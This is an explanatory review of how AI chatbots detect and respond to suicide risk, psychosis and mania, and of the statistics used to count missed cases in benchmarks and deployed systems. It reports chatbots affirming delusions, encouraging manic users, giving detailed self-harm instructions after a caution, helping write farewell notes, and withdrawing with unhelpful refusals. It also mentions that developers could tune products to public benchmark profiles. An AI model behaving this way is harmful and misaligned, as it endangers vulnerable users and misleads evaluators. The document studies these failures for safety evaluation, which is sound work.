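The simplest test sends a chatbot one written message at a time. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Alignment between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, had 13 clinicians sort 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. None of the three directly answered any question at the highest level. At the intermediate levels, they answered some questions and declined others without following the clinicians' ranking. According to PsyPost's *ai chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds*, chatbots that declined often made generic suggestions to talk to a friend or a professional, or to call a hotline. ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated hotline number instead of 988, the current US crisis line. Companies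 have since replaced all of these models.

The clinicians graded the questions without assessing the people who might send them. A worried parent and a suicidal teenager can send the same question, so a chatbot that answers directly has not necessarily missed a user at risk. A refusal also does not show that the chatbot identified the user as being in danger.

The study's 9,000 replies all come from 30 questions, so they carry less information than 9,000 independent observations would. Suppose a chatbot always fails on three of the questions and always succeeds on the other 27. It fails in 300 of its 3,000 replies, and treating each reply as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 11% for its failure rate. But for estimating how it would handle other questions, the sample size is 30, and the interval is 2% to 27%. Repeating a question shows whether a chatbot is consistent and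 can reveal a rare bad answer, but it does not add new kinds of question.

*What ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), an overview from the maker of a mental health app, describes several other tests of this type. In one, from 2025, none of 29 mental health chatbots met the researchers' full standard for responding to a crisis. Under an all-or-nothing standard, a chatbot that recognises the danger but leaves out one required step gets the same mark as one that notices nothing. In another test, a user mentioned having just lost a job and then asked a factual question that could help someone plan a suicide, and GPT-4o answered it. Few readers would be alarmed by either part of that message on its own.

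Moen also reports a result from a *Nature Medicine* study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for medical questions. The product's crisis banner appeared for four of 14 invented cases involving suicidal thoughts. Evaluators can count a banner as a flag without interpreting the reply. The banner's rate of 29% has a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 58%, which is poor even at the top of the range. However, the chatbot's written answers may still have addressed the danger when no banner appeared, and the invented cases are not a sample of the people who use the product.

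*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al., 2026) used a much larger and more varied set of 2,046 messages, drawn at random from 12 public collections of mental health text, including counselling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, sorted the messages into six kinds of crisis and a "no crisis" category, which held about 60% of them. The team chose this model because it agreed with four human experts slightly better than they agreed with one another (an average kappa of 0.65 against 0.55).

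Five models then answered every message three times, and GPT-4o mini graded the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

| Model | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, messages about self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | At most 1.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.5% |

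The overall rates look reassuring mainly because most of the messages were harmless. Messages about self-harm and suicidal thoughts made up a quarter of the set, but the published rates imply that they drew about 85% of Grok's harmful replies. Grok often gave a brief caution followed by detailed instructions for the harmful act. A grader who looked only for an expression of concern would have passed many of these replies.

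GPT-4o mini was rarely harmful, but 27% of its replies to suicidal messages received middling scores, often because it said it was sorry and could not provide the help the user needed. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, warn that a chatbot that withdraws when someone mentions suicidal thoughts may leave the person feeling dismissed and discourage them from seeking help elsewhere. If so, evaluators who count every refusal as a success overestimate how well the chatbot responds.

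GPT-5 nano, released about a year after GPT-4o mini, gave fewer harmful replies and more concrete help. GPT-4o mini also graded the replies, including its own, but it gave its own the lowest average score of the five, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured them. Its scores were within one point of the human raters' scores 84% of the time, while the two humans were within one point of each other 95% of the time.

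### Simulated conversations

A chatbot tested on single messages cannot ask a question and receive an answer. Spring Health, a US mental health company, therefore built a test of whole conversations, called VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), and made its code public. One language model plays a user from a written profile, the chatbot under test replies, and a second model assesses the finished conversation. The second model assesses whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, kept the conversation supportive and stayed within the limits of what an AI should do. It rates each point as "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm" or "high potential for harm", unless the conversation contained no risk to respond to.

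To check whether such a judge can be trusted, Bentley and colleagues generated 90 conversations from ten profiles, with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as the chatbots under test. Six clinicians employed by Spring Health rated the conversations, three to each, without knowing which chatbot had written the replies. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha. GPT-4o, the main judge, scored 0.81 against the clinicians' majority view, and three other models scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

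The clinicians agreed with each other far more than did the three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, whose scores for similar material hardly matched. Using a form with 30 specific items probably helped, and having a common employer and training together may have helped too. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians from elsewhere might agree less.

When two of these clinicians disagreed, most often one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. This can happen because a single item on the form may decide the whole rating. The judges identified only 77% to 85% of the ratings on which most clinicians saw high potential for harm. In 1,350 comparisons with individual clinicians, GPT-4o's rating was too lenient 61 times and too harsh 53 times. Because these errors partly offset each other, its average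 rating for a chatbot may be about right even though some of its ratings of particular conversations are badly wrong.

The judge's reliability also depended on the chatbot. Its agreement with the clinicians was 0.92 for GPT-4o's conversations but 0.71 for Gemini 3 Pro's. Bentley and colleagues had noticed in practice sessions that raters were less consistent when rating chatbots that gave longer replies covering several things at once. A small difference between two chatbots' scores could therefore come from the judging.

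In *VERA-MH* (2026), Belli, Bentley and colleagues ran a newer version with 100 profiles on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and other models. They publish a grid of 20 percentages for each model instead of a single score, which can show that one chatbot is better than another at asking about risk but worse at referring people to help. Spring Health had already announced "meaningful differences" between the major models in *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026), but gave no figures.

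Spring Health also tests its own AI product with VERA-MH and describes improving it over repeated rounds to a score of 82. This is a sensible way to find and fix faults, but the profiles are public and do not change, and Belli and colleagues warn that developers could fit a product to them. A score reached by working on the test is weaker evidence of how the product will perform with new users than the same score on a first attempt.

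Dangers other than suicide can also develop during a conversation. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called SIM-VAIL, which used 30 simulated users. Each had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment) and wanted one of six things, such as agreement with a belief or permission to do something risky. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. A language model then scored every exchange on 13 kinds of risk.

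On the general scale for concerning behaviour, the chatbots did worst with psychosis and mania and best with OCD. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk score and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were safer than older ones, except in the Grok family.

Risk also increased as conversations went on, most steeply in mania and psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues give the example of a user with mania who describes exciting plans that leave little time for sleep. The chatbot responds enthusiastically, so the user takes on more and sleeps less. A single encouraging reply would not harm most people, so a test that graded each reply separately could pass them all. But part of the measured increase may come from the study's design. A conversation could stop as soon as the simulated user had obtained a clear failure, which puts that failure in the last exchange.

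The check on SIM-VAIL's judge was less demanding than Bentley and colleagues'. The judge separated high-risk from low-risk conversations almost perfectly (median AUC 0.98), but the team had picked those conversations because their risk was clearly high or low. The figure therefore has spectrum bias, as it would in any test on easy cases.

Mpathic, a Seattle company, had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each with 10 to 15 turns, along with a separate test on eating disorders. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. According to the technology news site GeekWire, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score on suicide, while GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm but was not always proactive enough.

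Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI systems behave, published the largest of these tests in August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. The simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and many were deliberately difficult cases. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

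Models improved substantially over two years. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations, while the newest models did so in about 2% to 36%, depending on the model. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support more often than older models did. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, not in the apps where most people had used them, so the older rates may not match what those people experienced.

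### Recognising danger and acting on it

Because a chatbot can notice danger and still answer badly, only some bad replies are failures of detection. The GPT-4o judge's ratings of the 90 conversations in Bentley and colleagues' study separate detection from response unusually clearly:

| What the judge assessed | Conversations with high potential for harm (of 90) |
|---|---|
| Detecting possible risk | 0 |
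| Asking about it directly | 45 |
| Guiding the user to human help | 50 |
| Keeping the conversation supportive | 0 |
| Respecting the limits of AI | 3 |

In half of the conversations, the chatbot did not find out whether the user was suicidal or safe. The most common failure in guiding people to help was that the chatbot did not both offer mental health resources and encourage the user to turn to someone they trusted. In another 11 conversations, it did not name a valid 24-hour crisis service.

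The zero in the first row may leave out missed cases, because the judge works from the same text as the chatbot. If both overlook a hint, the judge marks the conversation as containing no risk. The zero therefore does not mean that the chatbots had a sensitivity of 100%. Belli and colleagues say that the detection score should not stand alone as a measure of accuracy.

Newer models show the same pattern. In October 2026, the AI company Scale AI published DistressBench, a test of leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports that in about 35% of test conversations, the model correctly identified the user's distress but did not refer the person to a resource such as a suicide hotline. The headline mistakenly describes this as 35% of chatbots. The failure was most common in conversations with several turns, where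 models tended to offer sympathy instead of a referral. An evaluator who counted only a referral as flagging a user would classify that 35% as missed cases and put the models' sensitivity at 65% or less.

The distinction matters because the two failures have different remedies. In this invented example, two chatbots each talk to 100 users at risk:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that the user is at risk | 95 | 62 |
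| Recognises it and refers the user to help | 60 | 60 |

Chatbots A and B both score 60% on a test that measures only referrals. If the developer adds a helpline banner that appears whenever the chatbot detects danger, A will reach another 35 people and B only two more, so B needs a better detector.

Transluce compared models in the consumer apps with the same models in the developer interface and found that, apart from their banners, the apps were not generally safer. VERA-MH scores only the text of the reply, not banners or any human follow-up, so it can mark a chatbot down for leaving out a crisis number that the app would have shown beside the reply.

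A model may also recognise a problem when someone asks about it directly and still not act on it in conversation. In Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini labelled the self-harm messages as self-harm, but it later graded 2.9% of its own replies to them as harmful. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) found something similar with simulated users who held delusional beliefs. The models criticised the claims correctly when Luthra presented them alone, but affirmed the same claims during a conversation. Telling a model to be honest produced some pushback, which faded within a few turns. Luthra ran most of these experiments on one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and the samples were small. Still, a test that only asked models to label statements would have missed the failure.

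Replies that are both helpful and harmful are the hardest to classify. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, an article on Transluce's results, reports that the two behaviours increasingly appear together. A model may urge the user to seek support and, in the same reply, help with a farewell note or a story about the user's own suicide. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting" distress behind such requests. That explanation fits a model that writes the note without comment, but one that adds a hotline number has probably detected the danger and written the note anyway. Evaluators need to score the advice to seek support and the harmful help separately, because a single yes-or-no score leaves one of them out.

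### How realistic are the simulated users?

Testing with simulated users has advantages despite their faults. It doesn't expose real people in crisis to dangerous answers. Researchers can also give the same simulated user to 77 versions of a model, which Transluce points out is impossible with real people because no two of them ever have the same conversation. Developers can run the test before they release a model. The test is also cheap, as Belli and colleagues put the cost of a VERA-MH run at around $220 in May 2026.

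Simulation can also supply rare cases. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, researchers would have to sample about 67,000 users at random, and read a great many private conversations, to find 100 such users. A simulator can generate 100 in an afternoon, including kinds of people that a small random sample would probably miss.

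Tests with simulated users are only as good as the simulator. Clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study rated the simulated users' realism on a scale from 1 (not at all realistic) to 5. The median rating was 4 for how they presented as people with mental health problems, but 3 for how they communicated. Raters said that the users tended to repeat themselves. Early versions of Belli and colleagues' simulated users also communicated unrealistically, writing several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanking the chatbot profusely. The researchers have since instructed the simulator to match the profile's style and to leave if the conversation is no longer useful, and many simulated users now quit in apparent frustration.

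Realism ratings are hard to interpret because clinicians know how patients talk in therapy, and people are usually more direct with a chatbot. A clinician might rate a blunt message as less realistic even though a real user could easily have typed it.

A more serious problem is that the simulated users often did not behave as their profiles required. Each profile specified whether the user would be slightly, moderately or very open about suicidal thoughts. The clinicians' ratings of openness matched the profile only 36.5% of the time. Random guessing would have matched about a third of the time if the three levels were equally common in the profiles. Guarded users are the ones a chatbot is most likely to miss, so a test that cannot reliably simulate them may make detection look easier than it is. Researchers can partly get around this by grouping conversations by the clinicians' ratings of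 openness instead of the profiles.

The simulated users conveyed their intended level of suicide risk better, and the clinicians' ratings matched it 72% of the time. In 53 of 208 ratings, which made up nearly all of the mismatches, the clinician saw less risk in the conversation than the profile specified. These simulated users resemble Beth, whose transcript gave no sign of the suicidal thoughts she later described to an interviewer. A chatbot that treats such a user as low-risk is wrong if the reference standard is the profile, but right if it is the clinicians' rating. An evaluator therefore has to decide which standard to use before calculating sensitivity.

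Transluce tried to make its simulated users more realistic by using information about real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations. These patterns should help the simulations match real users' tone, message length and subjects. They may not help with simulating people who hide their distress, because a company that searches for mental health conversations will mainly find those in which the subject is apparent.

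Running more conversations with the same users does not solve the problem either, because it measures the chatbot more precisely on those users without adding new ones. Transluce's 50,000 conversations involve 157 users, SIM-VAIL's 810 involve 30, and Bentley and colleagues' 90 involve ten. Repeating McBain and colleagues' 30 questions has the same limitation.

### Comparing models and counting missed cases

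The tests differ in ways that decide which measures of accuracy anyone could calculate from them.

| Test | Cases | Who set the correct answer | Non-cases | Detection scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | Written questions | 13 clinicians | Low-risk questions | No |
| 29 mental health chatbots | Written prompts | The researchers | None | No |
| ChatGPT Health | Written patient cases | The researchers | None among the 14 | Yes, by the banner |
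| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | Messages from public datasets | GPT-4o mini, checked against four experts | 60% of messages | Only when choosing the model to label the messages |
| VERA-MH (Belli and colleagues) | Simulated users | LLM judge, checked against six clinicians | 10% of profiles | Yes, but not as a standalone measure |
| SIM-VAIL (Weilnhammer and colleagues) | Simulated users | LLM judge, checked by one psychiatrist | None | No |
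| Transluce | Simulated users | LLM judges, checked against human labels | None | No |

Almost nothing in this table can be used to calculate a specificity. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most evaluations in this field have concentrated on emergencies. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues did include more than 1,200 messages without a crisis, but they graded whether the replies were appropriate, not whether the model treated the person as being at risk. Someone could still count the unnecessary crisis responses in those replies.

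VERA-MH has a control group of ten profiles with no suicide risk, and Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations for each. Even if a chatbot raised no false alarm in any of these 20 conversations, its specificity could be as low as 83%. VERA-MH also rates false alarms as having low potential for harm and failures to recognise risk as having high potential. That may be right, but it gives a developer who trains a chatbot to do well on this test much more reason to avoid missed cases than false alarms.

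The tests are much better at comparing models. If two chatbots talk to the same simulated users, any lack of realism affects both, so a large difference between them is unlikely to come from the simulator alone. Three teams using different cases and judges found that newer models usually do better: Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues with OpenAI's small models, Weilnhammer and colleagues with most of nine chatbots, and Transluce with 77 versions. Across the tests, models still have trouble with indirect hints, long conversations and dangerous requests that look like ordinary tasks.

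The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. OpenAI tests its own models with simulated users, and other developers may do the same. A model may have improved less with real people in distress than with simulated ones.

These failure rates, like those from OpenAI's deliberately hard test sets, do not show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. Transluce, for example, designed many of its simulated users to be difficult. To estimate ordinary failure rates from its results, researchers would need to know how common each kind of user is among the chatbot's real users, and whether real people of that kind write as the simulated ones do.

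Even then, some missed cases would go unnoticed. The judges in most of these tests would count Beth's conversation as a success because they see only the transcript, in which the chatbot asked about suicide and she said no.

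## How can missed cases be counted in a deployed system?

A company that runs a chatbot has real conversations, which tests with simulated users lack, but the cases its detector missed are scattered among the huge number of conversations it did not flag. Reviewers who read only the flagged conversations can calculate the PPV but learn nothing about the at-risk users the detector missed.

*Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* examined a chatbot that answers questions about Parkinson's disease. Automated screening flagged 212 of 2,035 conversations, and users gave negative or mixed feedback on 12 others. Experts reviewed these 224 and confirmed five critical failures. In three of them, a user was explicitly suicidal and the chatbot did not escalate. The other 1,811 conversations did not go through this review, so three is the minimum number of such failures.

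### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when a test's result influences who receives the reference standard, and researchers then treat the people who received it as if they were everyone who took the test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if most of those people tested positive, sensitivity comes out too high and specificity too low. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

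Suppose a detector checks 100,000 conversations and flags 1,000. Reviewers read all the flagged conversations and 2,000 of the others, chosen at random.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Conversations reviewed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| True cases found | 500 | 2 |
| Estimated true cases in total | 500 | 99 |

Among the conversations that reviewers read, the detector caught 500 of 502 cases, a sensitivity of 99.6%. But the reviewers read every flagged conversation and only one in 49.5 of the others, so the two missed cases they found suggest that the detector probably missed about 99 in total. Its sensitivity is then 500 out of 599, or about 83%. The same correction raises specificity from 80% to 99.5%. It leaves the PPV at 50%, because reviewers read every flagged conversation.

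When reviewers read all the flags, the corrected formula is:

sensitivity = true flags / (true flags + missed cases in the sample × unflagged conversations / unflagged conversations reviewed)

This is a simple case of a correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes it, their method uses the proportion of true cases among the verified people to estimate the number among the unverified. It does this separately for people who tested positive and people who tested negative, so it also works when reviewers check only some of the flags.

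Correcting for verification bias can reverse a study's conclusion. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of a scan for cancer, with biopsy as the reference standard. Of 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer. Among the patients who have biopsies, the scan's sensitivity is 91% and its specificity is 58%. After correction, its sensitivity is 57% and its specificity is 91%.

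Begg and Greenes's method assumes that people whom researchers verified resemble unverified people with the same test result. Random selection makes this true, apart from chance differences. If staff instead review unflagged conversations that worry them, they will probably find more cases than a random sample would contain, and multiplying by 49.5 will overstate the number missed. Even the PPV can be wrong if reviewers choose which flagged conversations to check for reasons other than the flag itself. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes this problem for predictive values in general.

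Psychiatric surveys have long sampled people who screened negative. In Germany's 1998 national survey, described in *Psychiatric disorders and urbanization in Germany*, researchers sought structured interviews with everyone who screened positive for a mental disorder and a random half of those who screened negative, then weighted the results. In an Australian survey, reported in *Psychosis prevalence and physical, metabolic and cognitive co-morbidity*, researchers interviewed 1,825 people who screened positive for psychosis and 164 who screened negative.

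### How uncertain is an estimate based on two cases?

In the worked example, the corrected sensitivity of 83% depends on two conversations. The 95% confidence interval for two cases in 2,000 is 0.012% to 0.36%, so the detector may have missed from 12 to about 357 cases. Its sensitivity could be anywhere from 58% to 98%.

The next table shows what would happen if the detector had missed 99 cases and different reviewers each drew a random sample of 2,000.

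| Missed cases in the sample | Corrected sensitivity | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 13% |
| 1 | 91% | 27% |
| 2 | 83% | 27% |
| 3 | 77% | 18% |
| 4 | 72% | 9% |
| 5 or more | 67% or less | 5% |

About one company in eight would find no missed cases and could report a sensitivity of 100%, even after applying the correction properly. Cronin and Vickers found an example in a published cervical cancer study of 435 participants, 122 of whom had the reference examination. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because none of the verified participants was a missed case. One missed case among them would have reduced the figure to 70%.

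Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which only 10% received the reference standard, mostly people with high test scores. The corrected AUC was about as imprecise as one from a study of 100 people who had all received the reference standard. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

A sample with no missed cases still sets a limit on how many there could be. If a share p of the unflagged conversations are missed cases, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so researchers use 3/n as an upper 95% bound, called the rule of three. After 2,000 reviews without a missed case, the bound is 0.15%. The 99,000 unflagged conversations could therefore still include about 149 missed cases, which would make the sensitivity 77%.

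*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) derives confidence intervals for this design, in which reviewers check everything flagged and a random sample of the rest. The method was developed for software that searches health records, and the paper illustrates it with an algorithm that detects breast cancer recurrence. For the worked example, the paper's formula gives an interval of 56% to 95%. This differs slightly from the range of 58% to 98% because the formula uses an approximation that is rough with only two missed cases.

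Tang and colleagues also suggest using a first round of reviews to decide whether to sample more heavily from unflagged records with higher risk scores. Suppose that 80 of the 99 missed cases are among the 4,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. If reviewers draw 600 of their 2,000 conversations from that group and the rest from the other unflagged conversations, and weight each group separately, the standard error of the estimated number of missed cases falls from about 69 to about 41. In Tang and colleagues' simulations, this approach helped when missed cases were concentrated in particular risk groups, but helped little when the scores predicted missed cases poorly. It would therefore do little to find people whose messages contained no signs of risk that the detector could recognize.

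### The audit of 20,000 Ash conversations

Slingshot AI has published an unusually detailed attempt to count missed cases in real conversations with its chatbot, Ash. Ash can give a user crisis resources in its reply, and a separate classifier, which reads only the user's messages, can trigger a banner that shows them. A user at risk goes without these resources only if both fail.

The audit, first reported in *Beyond Simulations*, had four steps:

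1. Slingshot randomly selected 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research, half from September 2025 and half from December.
2. An LLM judge checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury.
3. If the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.
4. The psychologists recorded whether there was a risk and, if so, whether the chatbot had given crisis resources.

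In September, a flag from one of the judge's four runs was enough to send a conversation to the psychologists. This produced more false alarms than they could keep up with, so in December Slingshot required flags from three runs. The published totals imply these results:

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
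| Sent to the psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed by them as showing risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed, but without crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier had therefore missed 80 conversations that the psychologists confirmed. The chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of these. The other three involved self-injury without suicidal intent.

In screening, the false-negative rate is the share of true cases that the system missed. Insel instead reports three "false negatives" out of 800 conversations that the judge flagged, or 0.38%. The psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800, and they did not review another 456 in this part of the audit because the classifier had already flagged them. A judge that raised more false alarms would lower the 0.38% even if the system missed just as many cases.

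Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, the chatbot failed to give crisis resources in three, or 3.75% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 10.6%). This rate excludes the cases that the classifier caught, so it is not the failure rate of the whole system. If all 456 conversations flagged by both the judge and the classifier were true cases, the system failed in three of 536 cases, or 0.6%. If only half were, it failed in three of 308, or 1.0%.

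All of these figures leave out cases that the judge missed. The early version of the paper describes its failure rate as a lower bound for this reason, and Insel makes the same point. Slingshot later added a check that did not depend on the judge. Clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from the full 20,000, without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided. Because every conversation had the same chance of selection, the results need no weighting.

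The clinicians found six cases, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all six. The judge, using the December rule, had flagged the same six and five others. The judge's sensitivity was 100% (95% confidence interval 54% to 100%) and its specificity was 99.2%. Its positive predictive value was 54.5% (six of 11; interval 23% to 83%).

Slingshot applied the rule of three to the 600 conversations and reported an upper bound of 0.5% on the rate of missed cases. This means that probably no more than one in 200 of all conversations both showed a risk and lacked crisis resources. However, only about one conversation in 100 showed a risk, so a system could stay within this bound while failing about half of the users at risk. The bound on the failure rate among those users has to be calculated from the six cases alone. With no failures in six, the equivalent upper bound is 39%.

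The random sample also provides a rough estimate of the classifier's own sensitivity. Scaling up six cases in 600 gives about 200 in the full 20,000. The classifier missed at least 80, so if the total was 200, it caught no more than about 60%. The confidence interval for the total is wide, at roughly 70 to 430 cases, but even with 430 the classifier would have caught no more than about 81%. Ash did well in this audit largely because the chatbot gave crisis resources in cases the classifier did not flag.

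Slingshot's researchers were auditing their own company's product, although the blinding in the random sample reduces the risk of bias. They note that users who agreed to share their data may differ from others in distress, trust or engagement. They add that 600 conversations are too few to reveal rare but serious failures, and that the audit cannot count cases that the software and the clinicians all missed. They tested only for suicide risk and self-injury, and say that psychosis, mania and eating disorders would need their own instructions for the judge and checks by clinicians.

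### Crisis Message Detector-1

Two other companies have published sensitivities for detectors in daily use, but neither reported a blinded review of a random sample of unflagged conversations. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes the older system, Crisis Message Detector-1, which the US telehealth company Cerebral used on messages from patients to their care teams. The system screened for possible suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-injury and domestic violence. It first discarded messages that contained none of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness", and then scored the rest with a simple statistical model.

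Swaminathan and colleagues report a sensitivity of 97.5% and a PPV of 66% for the 102,471 messages the system checked in October 2022. Crisis specialists reviewed every flag and marked it as appropriate or inappropriate. To find crisis messages the system had not flagged, the team relied on Cerebral's ordinary procedures, which required staff to pass any crisis message to the specialists. The specialists recorded these as missed cases, and the team presumed that every other unflagged message was harmless.

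This is better than checking only the flags, because staff were supposed to read every message. But the specialists examined the flagged messages closely, while support staff came across the others during their normal work. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this differential verification, and warns that using a better reference standard for positive results than for negative ones leads to overestimates of both sensitivity and specificity.

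Staff recorded 17 missed cases. The published figures imply a little over 500 true flags and more than 100,000 unflagged messages. If one in every 1,000 unflagged messages contained a crisis that staff did not report, there would be about 100 more missed cases and the sensitivity would be about 81%. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged messages could have tested whether staff had overlooked cases at that rate.

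The published counts are also inconsistent. The 97.5% sensitivity matches 13 missed cases among the 529 crisis messages that got through the word filter. Swaminathan and colleagues say the filter excluded four more crisis messages, but their table lists 28. If the table is right, the sensitivity of the whole system would be about 93%.

The study still shows the value of testing a system in use. On an earlier set of 481 messages, the model's specificity was 12%, compared with 97% in October among messages that passed the word filter. The team had taken many of the earlier messages from the week before a patient's recorded crisis, so even the harmless ones probably resembled crisis messages more than ordinary messages do.

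### Supportiv's peer-support chats

Supportiv is an anonymous US service on which small groups of people talk about their problems with a trained moderator present. An AI model alerts the moderator to possible suicidal thoughts, and moderators can also act without an alert. If they suspect a risk, they ask the user directly about suicide. Shukla, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, compared the model's flags with the moderators' decisions during 2024:

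| | Moderator identified a risk | Moderator did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged | 12,602 | 14,735 | 27,337 |
| AI did not flag | 1,799 | 140,666 | 142,465 |
| Total | 14,401 | 155,401 | 169,802 |

Taking the moderators' decisions as correct gives the model a sensitivity of 87.5%, a specificity of 90.5% and a PPV of 46.1%.

A moderator was present whether or not the AI raised a flag, so these figures do not come from reviewing the flags alone. But the moderators could see the flags, and the model raised its flag before the moderator asked about suicide in 81% of the cases with active suicidal thoughts and 78% of those with passive ones. An alert may have led a moderator to find a case that they would otherwise have missed, which then appears in the table as a correct flag. Moderators had no such prompt in chats without a flag, and cases that both they and the AI missed count as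 true negatives. This makes the model's sensitivity look higher than it is.

If 1% of the 140,666 chats in which neither raised a concern contained a real risk, there would be about 1,400 more missed cases, and the sensitivity would fall to about 80%. Some of the AI's 14,735 unconfirmed flags may also have been correct, which would raise the sensitivity.

Shukla and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as a further check and report that it rarely disagreed with the moderators. A clinical expert reviewed the disagreements, but the moderators' judgement remained the final standard. A language model that reads the same chat may overlook the same hints as the moderators.

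Shukla and colleagues conclude from the negative predictive value of 98.7% that everyone whom the model classified as not suicidal was in fact not suicidal. This conclusion is inconsistent with their own table, in which moderators identified a risk in 1,799 chats that the model did not flag. Shukla and colleagues are all current or former Supportiv employees, and they call for independent validation.

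### Missed cases that leave no trace in the text

Random sampling removes the bias in which conversations reviewers read, but reviewers would still count a conversation like Beth's as a true negative. Supportiv's moderators do question users, but only when they or the AI already suspect a risk.

One way to find such people is to screen all users at the start and also monitor what they write. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* describes a study that did both with adult users of a mental health chatbot. Among 650 people with symptoms, 133 (20.5%) screened positive for suicide risk. Over 30 days, conversations with the chatbot and further PHQ-9 questionnaires brought the number with at least one alert to 172.

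Researchers with both kinds of data could count how many of the 133 the monitoring would have flagged without the screening result. The rest would be missed cases, including people who reported something on a questionnaire that they never told the chatbot. But some people who agreed to take part did not complete the screening, and a count based on those who did may leave out users who were reluctant to disclose a risk.

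## What do missed cases and false alarms cost?

The harm done by a missed case or a false alarm depends on what the product does after a flag, so a company could not work out the harm from even an exact count of both. A person whose case is missed goes without whatever help the flag would have brought. If the product would only have shown a phone number the person already knew, the miss may have changed nothing.

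The possible responses range from mild to drastic:

| Response to a flag | Example | Cost of a false alarm | What a missed case loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | A chatbot asks whether the user is thinking about suicide | A few seconds, perhaps some irritation | An opening to talk about it |
| Helpline | Claude's crisis banner | A message to dismiss | A reminder that help exists |
| More cautious replies | ChatGPT's switch to a reasoning model | A stiff or unhelpful answer | A more careful answer |
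| Human review | OpenAI's safety reviewers | Reviewers' time and the user's privacy | A second judgement |
| Alert to a parent or friend | ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | A frightened relative and an exposed secret | Someone who checks in |
| Emergency services | ChatGPT urges the user to call them | A needless visit, perhaps a forced hospital stay | Possibly a rescue |

### Asking a direct question

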